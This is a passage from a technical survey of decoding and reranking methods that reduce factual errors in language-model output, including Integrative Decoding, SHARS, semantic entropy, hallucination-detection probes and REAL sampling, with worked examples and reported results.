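The improvement was smaller in human ratings than in SummaC scores. Three paid workers rated each sentence of Llama 2's summaries of 50 articles. On CNN/Daily Mail, 74.7% of ratings for Sample and Select reported no error, compared with 69.0% for beam search. On XSum, the figures were 74.1% and 73.9%. Many of the remaining ratings were for sentences that workers were instructed to mark as meaningless, such as an opening "Sure!", rather than for false statements. Contradictions and unsupported statements accounted for 8.1% of ratings for Sample and Select and 12.6% for beam search on CNN/Daily Mail, but 8.6% and 8.5% on XSum.

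The summaries don't seem to have become much vaguer. Their word overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-1) was about the same as with greedy decoding (0.337 versus 0.338 for Llama 2 on CNN/Daily Mail). The method may suit summarization better than other tasks, though, because the article supplies the facts and wording that the samples share. Malon and Zhu expect it to work on other tasks but say this needs testing.

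### Integrative Decoding

Counting shared words treats "the ship anchored off Cape Cod" and "the Mayflower reached Provincetown" as almost unrelated. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, avoid comparing texts altogether and use the model's own reading of earlier samples:

1. Sample k whole answers, $r_1, \dots, r_k$, to the question $x$.
2. For each one, build a prompt that contains the question, that sampled answer and an instruction to answer the question again.
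3. Run the model on all k prompts as a batch, and add up each token's log-probabilities across them.
4. Take the token with the highest total, append it to every prompt, and repeat until the new answer ends.

In symbols, the token at step $t$ is

$$\hat y_t = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p\bigl(v \mid x, r_j, x, \hat y_{<t}\bigr)$$

where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary and $\hat y_{<t}$ is the new answer so far. The method rests on an assumption that a model which has just read a draft naming Provincetown will tend to name it again, possibly in other words. Tokens that fit most of the drafts then get the highest totals. No separate confidence score exists, and the final answer can be a text that none of the samples contains.

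Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities. Suppose two of three drafts name Provincetown, and their prompts give Provincetown a probability of 0.7 and Plymouth 0.2, while the third prompt reverses these probabilities. The products are 0.098 for Provincetown and 0.028 for Plymouth, so Provincetown is chosen. But if the third prompt gives Plymouth 0.95 and Provincetown 0.02, the products are 0.038 for Plymouth and 0.0098 for Provincetown, so Plymouth is chosen even though only one draft names it. Self-consistency would choose Provincetown in both cases, because it gives every sample one vote.

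### Original results and later ones

Cheng and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on three tasks. TruthfulQA supplied 410 questions, Biographies asked for five achievements of each of 128 computer scientists, and LongFact asked for 120 detailed descriptions, often longer than a thousand tokens. For TruthfulQA and Biographies, they used whichever number of samples (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16) worked best on separate questions. For LongFact they used 16. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers or correct statements, first with greedy decoding and then with Integrative Decoding.

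| Model | TruthfulQA | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.7 → 55.9 | 16.2 → 17.3 | 88.1 → 89.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.4 → 63.4 | 26.6 → 42.0 | 90.0 → 92.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.9 → 78.8 | 18.6 → 22.6 | 91.2 → 91.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 56.3 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 35.5 | 90.0 → 91.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1 → 77.1 | 37.2 → 52.4 | 95.7 → 97.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 58.5 → 65.1 | 28.7 → 36.2 | 87.2 → 89.2 |

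Every figure rises, and refusals don't explain the TruthfulQA gains, since at least 99% of each of the six models' answers were informative. The abstract reports the largest gains, which are 11.2 points on TruthfulQA, 15.4 on Biographies and 8.5 on LongFact. The average gains in this table are 6.4, 8.3 and 1.5 points, respectively.

The abstract's figure for LongFact comes from a measure that also rewards the number of true facts. Most of the improvement comes from answers that list more facts, with about eight more true ones on average. The prompt probably contributed, because it included the instruction to answer again and "try to add more details". GPT-4 judged the LongFact statements without a reference text, but had Wikipedia material for the biographies.

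Part of the gain over greedy decoding on the biographies could also come from revising a draft, because the prompt included a warning that the draft might contain errors and an instruction to extract the correct information. But accuracy kept rising with the number of samples, which revision alone wouldn't explain. The rise was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of samples, so going from four samples to eight helps about as much as going from eight to sixteen. The method also worked on larger models, with gains on Biographies of 3.3 points for the Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 9.7 points for the one with 72 billion.

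To check that Integrative Decoding increases agreement, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate, from 0 to 1, how well eight sampled biographies supported each statement in the final one. The method scored higher than an ordinary sample for every model, but a larger rise in agreement did not always come with a larger gain in accuracy. GLM-4 had the largest rise in agreement, from 0.645 to 0.734, and gained 7.5 points in accuracy over greedy decoding. Llama-3 gained 15.4 points, although its agreement rose only from 0.632 to 0.682.

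In a small human evaluation, three students marked Llama-3's answers to 128 TruthfulQA questions. Integrative Decoding got 65.6% right. The next best method, in which the model reads all the samples together and writes a corrected answer, got 64.1%. The difference is two questions, although the paper calls its method significantly better.

One of the paper's examples shows how noisy automatic grading can be. When asked why chameleons change colour, Mistral with greedy decoding listed communication, camouflage and body temperature, and the grader marked the answer wrong. The answer from Integrative Decoding gave the same three reasons, and the grader marked it right.

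Chang and colleagues later tested Integrative Decoding in their paper on Monitoring Decoding, with much less favourable results. On TruthfulQA, it made Llama-3 slightly less truthful, whereas the original paper had reported a ten-point gain for the same model. Across three models and four question sets, it scored below greedy decoding in nine of twelve cases, or eight if a disputed TriviaQA figure is a misprint. It also took about nine times as long per token as greedy decoding.

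The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. The greedy scores for Llama-3 differ by almost ten points, so the prompts or the grading must have differed, and the later accuracy tests used only four samples. Losing in eight or nine of the twelve cases is still a poor record. The losses were largest on school mathematics, at 8 to 13 points. Drafts that solve a problem by different routes may favour different next tokens, which would harm a calculation more than a list of achievements.

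Chang and colleagues also argue that combining predictions token by token often makes the text incoherent and is sensitive to the sampling temperature. In the original paper, however, GPT-4 judged most pairs of greedy and integrated answers to be equally fluent, and accuracy on Biographies improved at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The method therefore looks promising for descriptive text, but its gains depend heavily on the setting.

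### Matching paraphrases

Any explicit measure of agreement has to recognise when two differently worded answers express the same fact. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the standard tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence with the same answer. Sentence encoders, which turn a text into a vector that represents its meaning, made the opposite mistake and gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other because they differed only in the key fact.

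The researchers then trained an encoder that reads the question together with each answer. Its training examples paired correct answers to the same question with each other and separated them from wrong ones. When existing agreement measures used this encoder, the best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest baseline. This AUROC was calculated across different questions, not among candidates for the same one, but the pairwise similarities could also be used to rank candidates.

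Long texts are harder to match because they can agree on some points and differ on others. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) encode whole outputs as vectors, group them into clusters and return the output nearest the centre of the largest cluster. This scored up to 17 points higher than a random pick on mathematics and up to 4 higher on programming, but only about one ROUGE-1 point higher on news summaries. ROUGE-1 measures shared words, so a good paraphrase raises the score little and the result may understate the benefit. A higher ROUGE-1 score also doesn't establish that the chosen summaries were more accurate.

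Comparing smaller pieces seems more informative. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) aligns several sampled biographies and separates the passages they share from those where they differ. In its example, a biography of the footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko, all the shared claims were accurate and most of the others were not. This is one hand-picked case, but all these methods depend on shared claims being accurate more often than the others.

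### Shared mistakes

Agreement between samples is a misleading confidence score when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. All five samples answer Canberra, the capital of Australia, while the correct answer, Melbourne, has a probability of at most 0.07. Better matching of paraphrases would not change this agreement.

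In summarization, unlike in answering questions from memory, the source article can be used to catch mistakes that the samples share. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) reranks 16 candidate summaries by a score that combines both each summary's agreement with 64 further samples and its consistency with the article. On validation data, this improved most measures of factual consistency, but on XSum the simpler methods often scored higher for general quality.

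### Agreement from beam search candidates

Fadeeva and colleagues address a different problem, the noise in agreement estimates from a few random samples. When answers are only two to four tokens long, 30 to 50% of ten samples are repeats of earlier ones, so much of the computation is wasted. Beam search always returns distinct candidates, and their probabilities are known. For beam candidates $b_1, \dots, b_M$, the agreement with an answer $y$ is

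$$A(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, s(b_i, y), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i)}{\sum_{j} p(b_j)}$$

where $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, which the researchers take from an entailment classifier. In their example about who sang "Thriller", two of five random samples say Michael Jackson and three say Prince, which puts the confidence in Michael Jackson at 0.4. Beam search finds both "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson", whose probabilities add up to 0.58.

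This estimate ignores every answer outside the beam. Fadeeva and colleagues state that it is still more accurate than $M$ random samples whenever the beam holds more than $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$ of the total probability. For ten candidates, this threshold is 84%. With the base version of Gemma 3 4B, 22.7% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions met the condition.

However, the condition doesn't guarantee the result. Suppose the beam holds 85% of the probability and all its candidates agree with the answer, while all outputs outside it disagree. True agreement is 0.85, but the beam estimate is 1, an error of 0.15. Ten random samples have a typical error of 0.11. The proof uses the largest possible sampling error, but a guarantee would need the smallest. A threshold of $M/(M+1)$, or 91% for ten candidates, works in every case, but even fewer questions would meet it.

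The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. They covered six models and six sets of questions, and measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least certain ones are removed. A score of 0 is no better than removing answers at random, and 1 is perfect. Beam search raised the score of the basic agreement measure for all six models, by about 0.03 on average. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.505 to 0.543, while base Qwen 3 8B barely changed, from 0.477 to 0.478. Three to five beam candidates gave most of the benefit.

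The advantage of beam candidates over random samples was clearest for short answers and became negligible at about seven tokens. Most sentences are longer than that, so replacing the random samples in Sample and Select with beam candidates might not improve its agreement scores. The experiments also compared confidence across different questions rather than between candidates for the same question.

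## SHARS: rejecting and redrawing doubtful sentences

Sample and Select always keeps one of its five candidate sentences, even when all five are probably wrong. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) introduces Segment-wise Hallucination Rejection Sampling (SHARS), which sets a minimum standard instead. The model writes one sentence at a time, a detector checks it for false statements, and the answer continues only from text that passes. If too many sentences fail in a row, the answer ends.

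SHARS redraws doubtful sentences to keep early errors from spreading. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues) found that later sentences tend to contain more unsupported claims, in models including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. This could be because errors spread, or because models start with the facts they can state most reliably and then run out. SHARS could help in both cases, since it can also stop generating early.

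### Keep, rewrite or discard

An account of *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* on Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, describes the procedure:

1. The model writes the next sentence.
2. The detector splits the sentence into single facts and judges each one.
3. If every fact passes, the sentence stays. If none passes, the program discards it. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from the list of facts that passed.
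4. After discarding a sentence, the program draws another.
5. The answer ends when the model finishes, when it reaches a length limit, or when N sentences in a row fail completely.

If the first N sentences all fail, SHARS declines to answer the question. If the failures come later, the user gets a shorter answer made up of the sentences that passed.

When SHARS rejects a sentence, it keeps that sentence in place while the model writes the next one, then deletes the rejected sentence. It does this because a model that is confident in a mistake will often repeat it if it draws again from the same point. If a biography of George Washington claims that he graduated from the College of William & Mary, the next sentence will probably be about something other than his education. As a result, SHARS often replaces a doubtful claim with a claim about something else instead of a corrected version.

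### Uncertainty over meanings

The detector uses semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. Like token probability, entropy is misleading if a program calculates it over wordings, since one answer can take several forms. Semantic entropy first groups the answers that mean the same thing:

$$H_s = -\sum_i p(C_i)\log p(C_i), \qquad p(C_i) = \sum_{y \in C_i} p(y)$$

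Here $C_i$ is a group of answers with the same meaning and $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, describes a common version that puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other and estimates $p(C_i)$ as the share of sampled answers in the group.

Suppose the model gives five answers to the question of where the Pilgrims first landed: "Provincetown", "At Provincetown", "It was Provincetown", "They landed at Provincetown" and "Plymouth". The Provincetown group has a share of 0.8 and contributes $-0.8\log 0.8$, or about 0.18 with natural logarithms. The Plymouth group has a share of 0.2 and contributes about 0.32, so the semantic entropy is about 0.50.

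Treating all five wordings as different would give an entropy of 1.61, the maximum for five answers. Semantic entropy would be 0 if all five had named Provincetown, but also if all five had named Plymouth. Like the agreement scores above, it therefore doesn't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time.

The value of 0.50 measures the model's uncertainty about the question, so it is the same whether the sentence being checked names Provincetown or Plymouth, unless the detector also compares the sentence with the sampled answers. Semantic entropy is therefore better at identifying subjects the model is unsure about than at choosing between two answers on the same subject.

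A long answer needs a separate check for each fact. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that entropy calculated over a whole summary measures its overall uncertainty but doesn't locate the doubtful claim. The same paper warns that sampling settings that produce too much variety inflate the entropy, while settings that produce too little can hide real inconsistency.

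HalluSE, the detector in SHARS, generates several questions about each fact, samples several answers to each question, and averages the entropies. It rejects the fact if the average exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues made two further changes to suit long text. HalluSE pairs each fact with the person or thing it concerns, because a question about when "he" was born could refer to anyone. It also prompts the model to list every valid answer. Otherwise, a question about which Nobel Prize Marie Curie won would split the samples between physics and chemistry, raising the entropy even though both answers are correct.

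These changes help, but the detector is still far from reliable. On FactualBio, a set of biographies, HalluSE detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.662 for a basic version of semantic entropy. P(True), which simply prompts the model to judge whether a claim is correct, reached 0.698 with far less computation.

### Fewer false facts and more true ones

Paper Notes gives these results for Qwen3-32B, an open model, on FActScore biographies with no length limit. Precision is the FActScore itself.

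| Method | Questions answered (%) | Supported facts per answer | Unsupported facts per answer | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 99.5 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4 |
| DoLa | 95.6 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 53.1 |
| ChatProtect | 98.9 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 54.4 |
| Self-Endorsement | 91.8 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2 |
| SHARS, set for information | 92.9 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5 |
| SHARS, set for precision | 82.4 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4 |

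DoLa adjusts token probabilities by comparing the model's layers, and ChatProtect looks for contradictions between sampled sentences. The strongest competitor, from *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (2024), checks individual facts for consistency across sampled answers. It answered about as many questions as the information setting of SHARS, but its precision was ten points lower.

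Precision can rise because an answer contains fewer false facts, because it contains more true ones, or because the model refuses the hardest questions. In the information setting, SHARS answers had on average 4.6 fewer unsupported facts and 2.0 more supported facts than greedy answers. Removing those 4.6 unsupported facts alone would have raised precision to about 70%, so the additional supported facts contributed only about four points.

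Refusals account for at most about 4 points of this 21-point gain. SHARS probably declined to write about the people on whom the model had the least information, which would raise its average. But even if greedy decoding had scored zero on all of those people, its average on the others would have been only 56.1%. In the precision setting, the same calculation gives 63.3%, so refusals could account for up to 11 of the 26 points.

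Users also don't lose many true facts. If the averages cover only answered questions, the information setting produced 10.9 supported facts per question asked, compared with 9.7 for greedy decoding and 9.1 for the precision setting. These counts don't measure how useful the facts are, because FActScore gives a vague fact the same credit as a specific one. Refusals were rarer on other tests, with Li and colleagues reporting answer rates of 98.4% for biographies limited to 200 words and 100% on LongFact.

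The method also improved precision with other models. It rose by 16 to 24 points with the smaller Qwen3-4B, and from 53.1% to 80.6% with a model trained using FactAlign, which rewards factual sentences during training.

### Rewriting, redrawing and the detector

When Li and colleagues replaced semantic entropy with plain token entropy, SHARS still reached a precision of 70.1%. They take this as evidence that checking each sentence during generation is effective in itself. The result also suggests that semantic entropy, the most computationally demanding part of the method, added only 3 to 8 points, depending on the setting. Testing a version that rejected facts at random would have shown more directly how much of the gain depends on having a detector at all.

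A second experiment varied what happens after a rejection, and whether the model rewrites sentences that mix accepted and rejected facts:

| Next candidate | Mixed sentences | Questions answered (%) | Precision (%) | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rejected sentence | Rewritten | 91.8 | 69.4 | 1.00 |
| Redrawn using temperature | Rewritten | 95.6 | 64.8 | 1.01 |
| Follows the rejected sentence | Discarded | 54.4 | 73.5 | 1.60 |
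| Redrawn using temperature | Discarded | 40.1 | 76.2 | 1.55 |

Without rewriting, SHARS left around half of the questions unanswered. Its precision was higher, but this is weak evidence that its sentences were better, because it skipped so many questions. Much of the method's practical value therefore comes from rewriting. Building a sentence from the accepted facts worked better than asking the model to delete the rejected ones, especially for small and medium-sized models.

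When the model rewrote mixed sentences, moving on from a rejected sentence gave a precision 4.6 points higher than redrawing it, in almost the same time. This fits the view that semantic entropy mainly identifies subjects to avoid. Moving on is more likely than redrawing to take the text from a doubtful subject to one the model can describe accurately.

SHARS uses roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding. Most of this probably goes into checking. Checking a sentence with three facts, using two questions per fact and five answers per question, requires generating 30 short answers, as well as splitting the sentence, writing the questions and grouping the answers. Self-Endorsement needs two to three times as much computation as SHARS to reach the same precision.

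### Setting a threshold instead of ranking

Ranking only requires a confidence score that puts candidates in the right order. SHARS accepts or rejects candidates one at a time, so its score must also mean roughly the same thing from one sentence to the next. Score B in the earlier example about Australia and the Pilgrims ranks perfectly but never rises above 0.02, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject everything.

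The opposite case shows how a threshold can raise accuracy without finding better answers. Score A gives 0.9 to every answer about Australia's capital and 0.1 to every answer about the Pilgrims, so ranking by it leaves accuracy over the two questions at 50%. With a threshold of 0.5, the program accepts any answer about Australia and never answers the question about the Pilgrims, so 90% of the answers it gives are right. Any report of precision for a method that can refuse should therefore include the share of questions it answers.

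Accepting or redrawing sentences one at a time usually takes fewer candidates than ranking several. A method that ranks five sentences generates and scores all five every time, even when the first is fine, while SHARS moves on as soon as one passes. However, SHARS may miss a better sentence because it accepts the first one that passes. A graphics processor can also generate five candidates as a batch, whereas redraws have to happen one after another.

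### A model that rejects its own reasoning steps

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, trained models to accept or reject their own reasoning steps. Their method, Self-Step Rejection, works on competition mathematics. A step can be up to 2,048 tokens long, much longer than a sentence. After each step, the program switches on a small trained adapter, and the same model reads the problem, the work so far and the new step. The program scores the step using the probabilities the model gives to a plus sign and a minus sign. If the score is too low, the program discards the step and draws another from the same point.

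Two limits reduce the amount of computation. Each position gets at most eight attempts, and if all eight fail, the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Each answer gets at most twelve rejections, after which the program accepts every later step without checking it. Unlike SHARS, Self-Step Rejection never refuses to answer when its candidates fail.

To train the adapter, Xiong and colleagues needed examples of good and bad steps. They estimated the chance that the model would reach the right answer from a given point by having it finish the solution 8 to 16 times. Comparing the estimates before and after each step was too noisy. In one solution by Qwen3-14B, the chance fell from 0.89 to 0.19 without a detectable drop at any single step. Reliably detecting a change of 0.05, about the average per step in that solution, would take around 1,600 continuations from before the step and another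 1,600 from after it.

The researchers therefore measured the total decline in the chance of success from the start. They labeled a step "reject" if it was the first at which the chance was clearly more than 30% below its starting value. If a problem starts at 0.80, the limit is 0.56. They labeled steps clearly above the limit "accept" and left everything after the rejected step out of training, because a low chance of success there may only reflect the earlier mistake. Xiong and colleagues also trained the adapter on pairs of good and bad steps from the same point, then refined it with reinforcement learning, using the correctness of final answers as the reward. Training took about 200 hours per model on one node of H200 GPUs.

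The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, 293 in all. The brackets contain the number of generated tokens relative to a single solution.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 54.5% (1.00) | 25.1% (1.00) | 56.7% (1.00) |
| Random rejection | 54.5% (1.14) | 20.9% (1.26) | 60.3% (1.14) |
| Redrawing steps with low confidence | 58.2% (0.98) | 22.9% (1.04) | 59.3% (1.00) |
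| Self-Step Rejection | 64.6% (1.21) | 30.5% (1.40) | 66.8% (1.28) |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 62.4% (8.11) | 30.2% (8.06) | 70.6% (7.34) |

Many studies of reranking don't include random rejection as a control. Rejecting steps at random didn't help Qwen, hurt the Llama model and raised GPT-OSS's accuracy by 3.6 points. Self-Step Rejection beat random rejection by 6.5 to 10.1 points, so most of its improvement comes from using the score to choose which steps to reject. Some of the problem sets contain only 30 problems, but the method raised accuracy for every model on every set.

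The gains also depended on learning to compare candidates from the same point. Without the paired examples, Qwen's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.5%. The adapter rejected 21% of Qwen's candidates, and the average step took 1.3 attempts. Only 0.4% of steps used all eight attempts, and 3% of problems used all twelve rejections. The full evaluation took 1.26 hours, compared with 1.09 for single solutions and 8.81 for the majority vote.

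These results concern reasoning more than the recall of facts, and there are reasons to expect the same rule to help less in a biography. When the researchers drew 27 possible next steps from one point in a solution, half of them left at least a 94% chance of success, and only two left 50% or less. With so few bad steps, redrawing one will usually produce a better one. But if a model doesn't know where someone was born, most new attempts will be wrong too. The training method also depends on problems with a final answer that a program can check, which a biography doesn't have.

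Even in mathematics, Qwen's accuracy with shorter steps was about the same as without rejection, at 54.7% for 256-token steps and 54.4% for 512-token steps. This may be because the adapter was trained on longer steps, but a factual sentence is shorter than either of these.

### Detecting false claims in long answers

SHARS can only reject errors that its detector catches, and false claims in long text are hard to detect. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the probabilities a model computes while writing can be used to identify false claims. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 200 LongFact prompts, and the researchers split the answers into claims and labelled each one using Google searches. On 223 true and 223 false claims, neither token probability nor entropy did reliably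 better than guessing. This held whether they averaged over all tokens, used only the least certain ones, or used only tokens related to names and other entities.

The explanation in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) is that the probability of a long claim reflects the model's confidence in the wording, which can be low for a true claim phrased unusually. The paper also cites two studies in which uncertainty measures designed for short answers worked poorly on long ones.

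When Qin and colleagues report that the model's internal states failed, they mean its output probabilities and entropy. Its activations were more informative, and a probe trained on them had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%. This measure averages the success rates on true and false claims, so guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each claim was true gave 69.9%, checking the claim against 20 more sampled answers gave 69.1%, and asking for a numerical probability gave only 53.4%. Fine-tuning the model to judge claims reached 76.1%, or 79.6% when the training also included explanations and related questions.

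The probe was less accurate on text that differed from its training data. When trained on LongFact and tested on biographies, it was 71.1% accurate, compared with 77.0% for a probe trained on biographies. Asking the model directly, without any training, gave 72.3%.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, obtained better results on a narrower task. Their probes detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details by scoring every token as the model writes it. For training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark which entities in thousands of long answers had support. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The adapter probe is trained together with small additions to the model's layers.

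| Detector | Long answers (LongFact) | Long medical answers (HealthBench) | Short answers (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Adapter probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Perplexity, which depends only on token probabilities, did clearly better than chance here. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model closer to the one Qin and colleagues used, it reached 0.76. The two studies used different models, prompts and labels, and judging a single name may be easier than judging a whole claim. Token probabilities therefore contain some information about errors in long text, though much less than activations do.

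The table may also help explain why SHARS worked fairly well with plain token entropy. If Li and colleagues measured entropy on the answers to the detector's questions, they were scoring short answers instead of long claims, and simple measures work better on short answers.

Linear probes could greatly reduce the computation needed for sentence-level checking. They use activations from the forward pass that produces the text, so they add almost no computation. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) found that probes using a single sample performed about as well as methods that need many. SHARS works with any detector, so a probe could replace HalluSE and its many sampled answers. The training examples are expensive to label, but a developer may not need new ones for each model. Obeso and colleagues trained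 a probe for a Mistral model on labelled text from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on the Mistral model's own text.

Even an AUROC of 0.90 leaves many errors in place. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real entities, the adapter probe caught 72% of the invented ones, and semantic entropy caught 39%. Suppose an answer contains 16 real entities and 4 invented ones, so that 80% are real. Deleting everything the probe flags would remove one or two real entities and leave about one invented one, raising the share of real entities to 93%. Using semantic entropy instead would remove as many real entities but raise the share only to 86%.

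The labels behind these measurements also contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and when the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The focus on entities is also a limitation, because many false statements contain only real ones. For example, "The Pilgrims first landed at Plymouth" names a real group and a real place but misstates the relationship between them.

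Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to intervene while Llama-3.3-70B was answering SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. If the probe's score for any token exceeded a threshold, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones. Unlike SHARS, the program didn't let the model try again after a stop, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those correct answers a second attempt would have recovered.

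## One draw made more cautiously: what reranking has to beat

A reranking method can look effective simply because researchers compared it with plain sampling, which is a weak baseline for factual questions. Suppose a model gives three possible answers well-calibrated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always returns the first answer, so it is right on 60% of such questions. Plain sampling returns each answer with the probability the model gave it, so it is right on only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%.

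Suppose a reranker samples five answers and keeps the one with the highest probability. The five samples include the top answer 99% of the time, so accuracy rises from 46% with plain sampling to almost 60%. But the method has only reproduced greedy decoding with five times the computation.

Greedy decoding never gets the Pilgrims question right, while sampling sometimes does. Which method is more accurate across questions depends on how often the most probable answer is correct.

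### How much accuracy sampling loses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, worked out conditions under which greedy decoding is sure to do at least as well as sampling. One of them follows from the fact that a method's average accuracy can't differ from its average confidence by more than its calibration error. Greedy decoding is therefore at least as accurate whenever

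$$c_{\text{greedy}} - c_{\text{sampling}} \ \ge\ \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{greedy}} + \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{sampling}}$$

where $c$ is the average probability of the answers that each method returns. In the example, the left side is 0.60 − 0.46 = 0.14, so the guarantee holds if the two calibration errors add up to 0.14 or less. If they add up to more, either method could be better.

The researchers tested three models that answer questions about images, using three benchmarks and three temperatures. Greedy decoding beat the best of six sampling methods in all but one of the 27 comparisons. In the exception, top-p sampling narrowly won (35.7% to 34.8%) with LLaVA-v1.5, an older model whose top answers were less well calibrated. On questions about charts, the smallest model answered 83.1% correctly with greedy decoding, 76.1% with plain sampling at a temperature of 1, and 48.3% at a temperature of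 2.

With text models, the difference between greedy decoding and sampling varies greatly by task. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 samples at temperature 1. On a corrected version of the MMLU exam, greedy decoding scored higher for six of seven models, by at most 2.7 points, and scored 2.9 points lower for Llama-3-8B. (For one of the six, Qwen2-7B, a second table in the paper has a lower greedy score, which would put greedy decoding slightly behind sampling.) On programming problems, greedy decoding scored higher for every model, by 5.5 to 26.7 points. Sampling did better for most models on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests.

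*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) makes a case against always using a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. The study had 35 open models answer questions about supplied documents. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For questions about things that didn't exist in the documents, a higher temperature led to the fewest invented answers in 53% of combinations. But a temperature of 0 came first in the other 47%, which is a fairly good result because the study compared it with three higher temperatures, and it would have come first only about a quarter of the time if temperature made no difference.

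A clearer drawback is that greedy decoding can get stuck repeating itself. When the input was 128,000 tokens long, Llama 3.1 8B ran past the length limit in 14% of its answers with greedy decoding (temperature 0) and 2% at temperature 1. For short factual answers, though, greedy decoding is usually the baseline that reranking has to beat.

### REAL sampling: a narrower choice where errors are likely

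Some uses of a language model need varied text, so always taking the top token isn't an option. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the random draw but adjusts the top-p threshold at every token, lowering it where the model seems more uncertain than it should be.

A wide spread of probabilities for the next token can mean that many words are acceptable, as at the start of a sentence, or that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Only a few words are acceptable after "The Pilgrims first landed at", so a wide spread there suggests a lack of knowledge. The researchers separate the two cases by comparing models of different sizes. If the spread is much narrower in larger models, they attribute it to a lack of knowledge, and if it is about the same at all sizes, to the text itself.

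They measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then trained a copy of the smallest model to predict, from the text so far, how entropy falls with size and where it would level off for an infinitely large model. The training needs no answers marked right or wrong. The threshold is

$$t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\hat e_{\text{model}} - \hat e_{\infty}}{T}\right)$$

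where $\hat e_{\text{model}}$ is the predicted entropy of the model that writes the text, $\hat e_{\infty}$ is the predicted entropy of the infinitely large one, and $T$ is a setting that controls how much variety remains.

A choice among three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90. If the small model predicts this value correctly and predicts an entropy of 0.10 for an infinitely large model, the threshold with $T = 1$ is $e^{-0.8}$, or 0.45, which leaves only the top token. If it predicts 0.85 for the infinitely large model, the threshold is 0.95 and all three tokens remain.

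In the first case, the method returns Plymouth because REAL sampling can remove less probable tokens but can't move Provincetown above Plymouth. The paper proves that an ideal version with $T = 1$ would exclude every false token, but the proof assumes that the most probable tokens are correct, and that assumption fails for a popular misconception.

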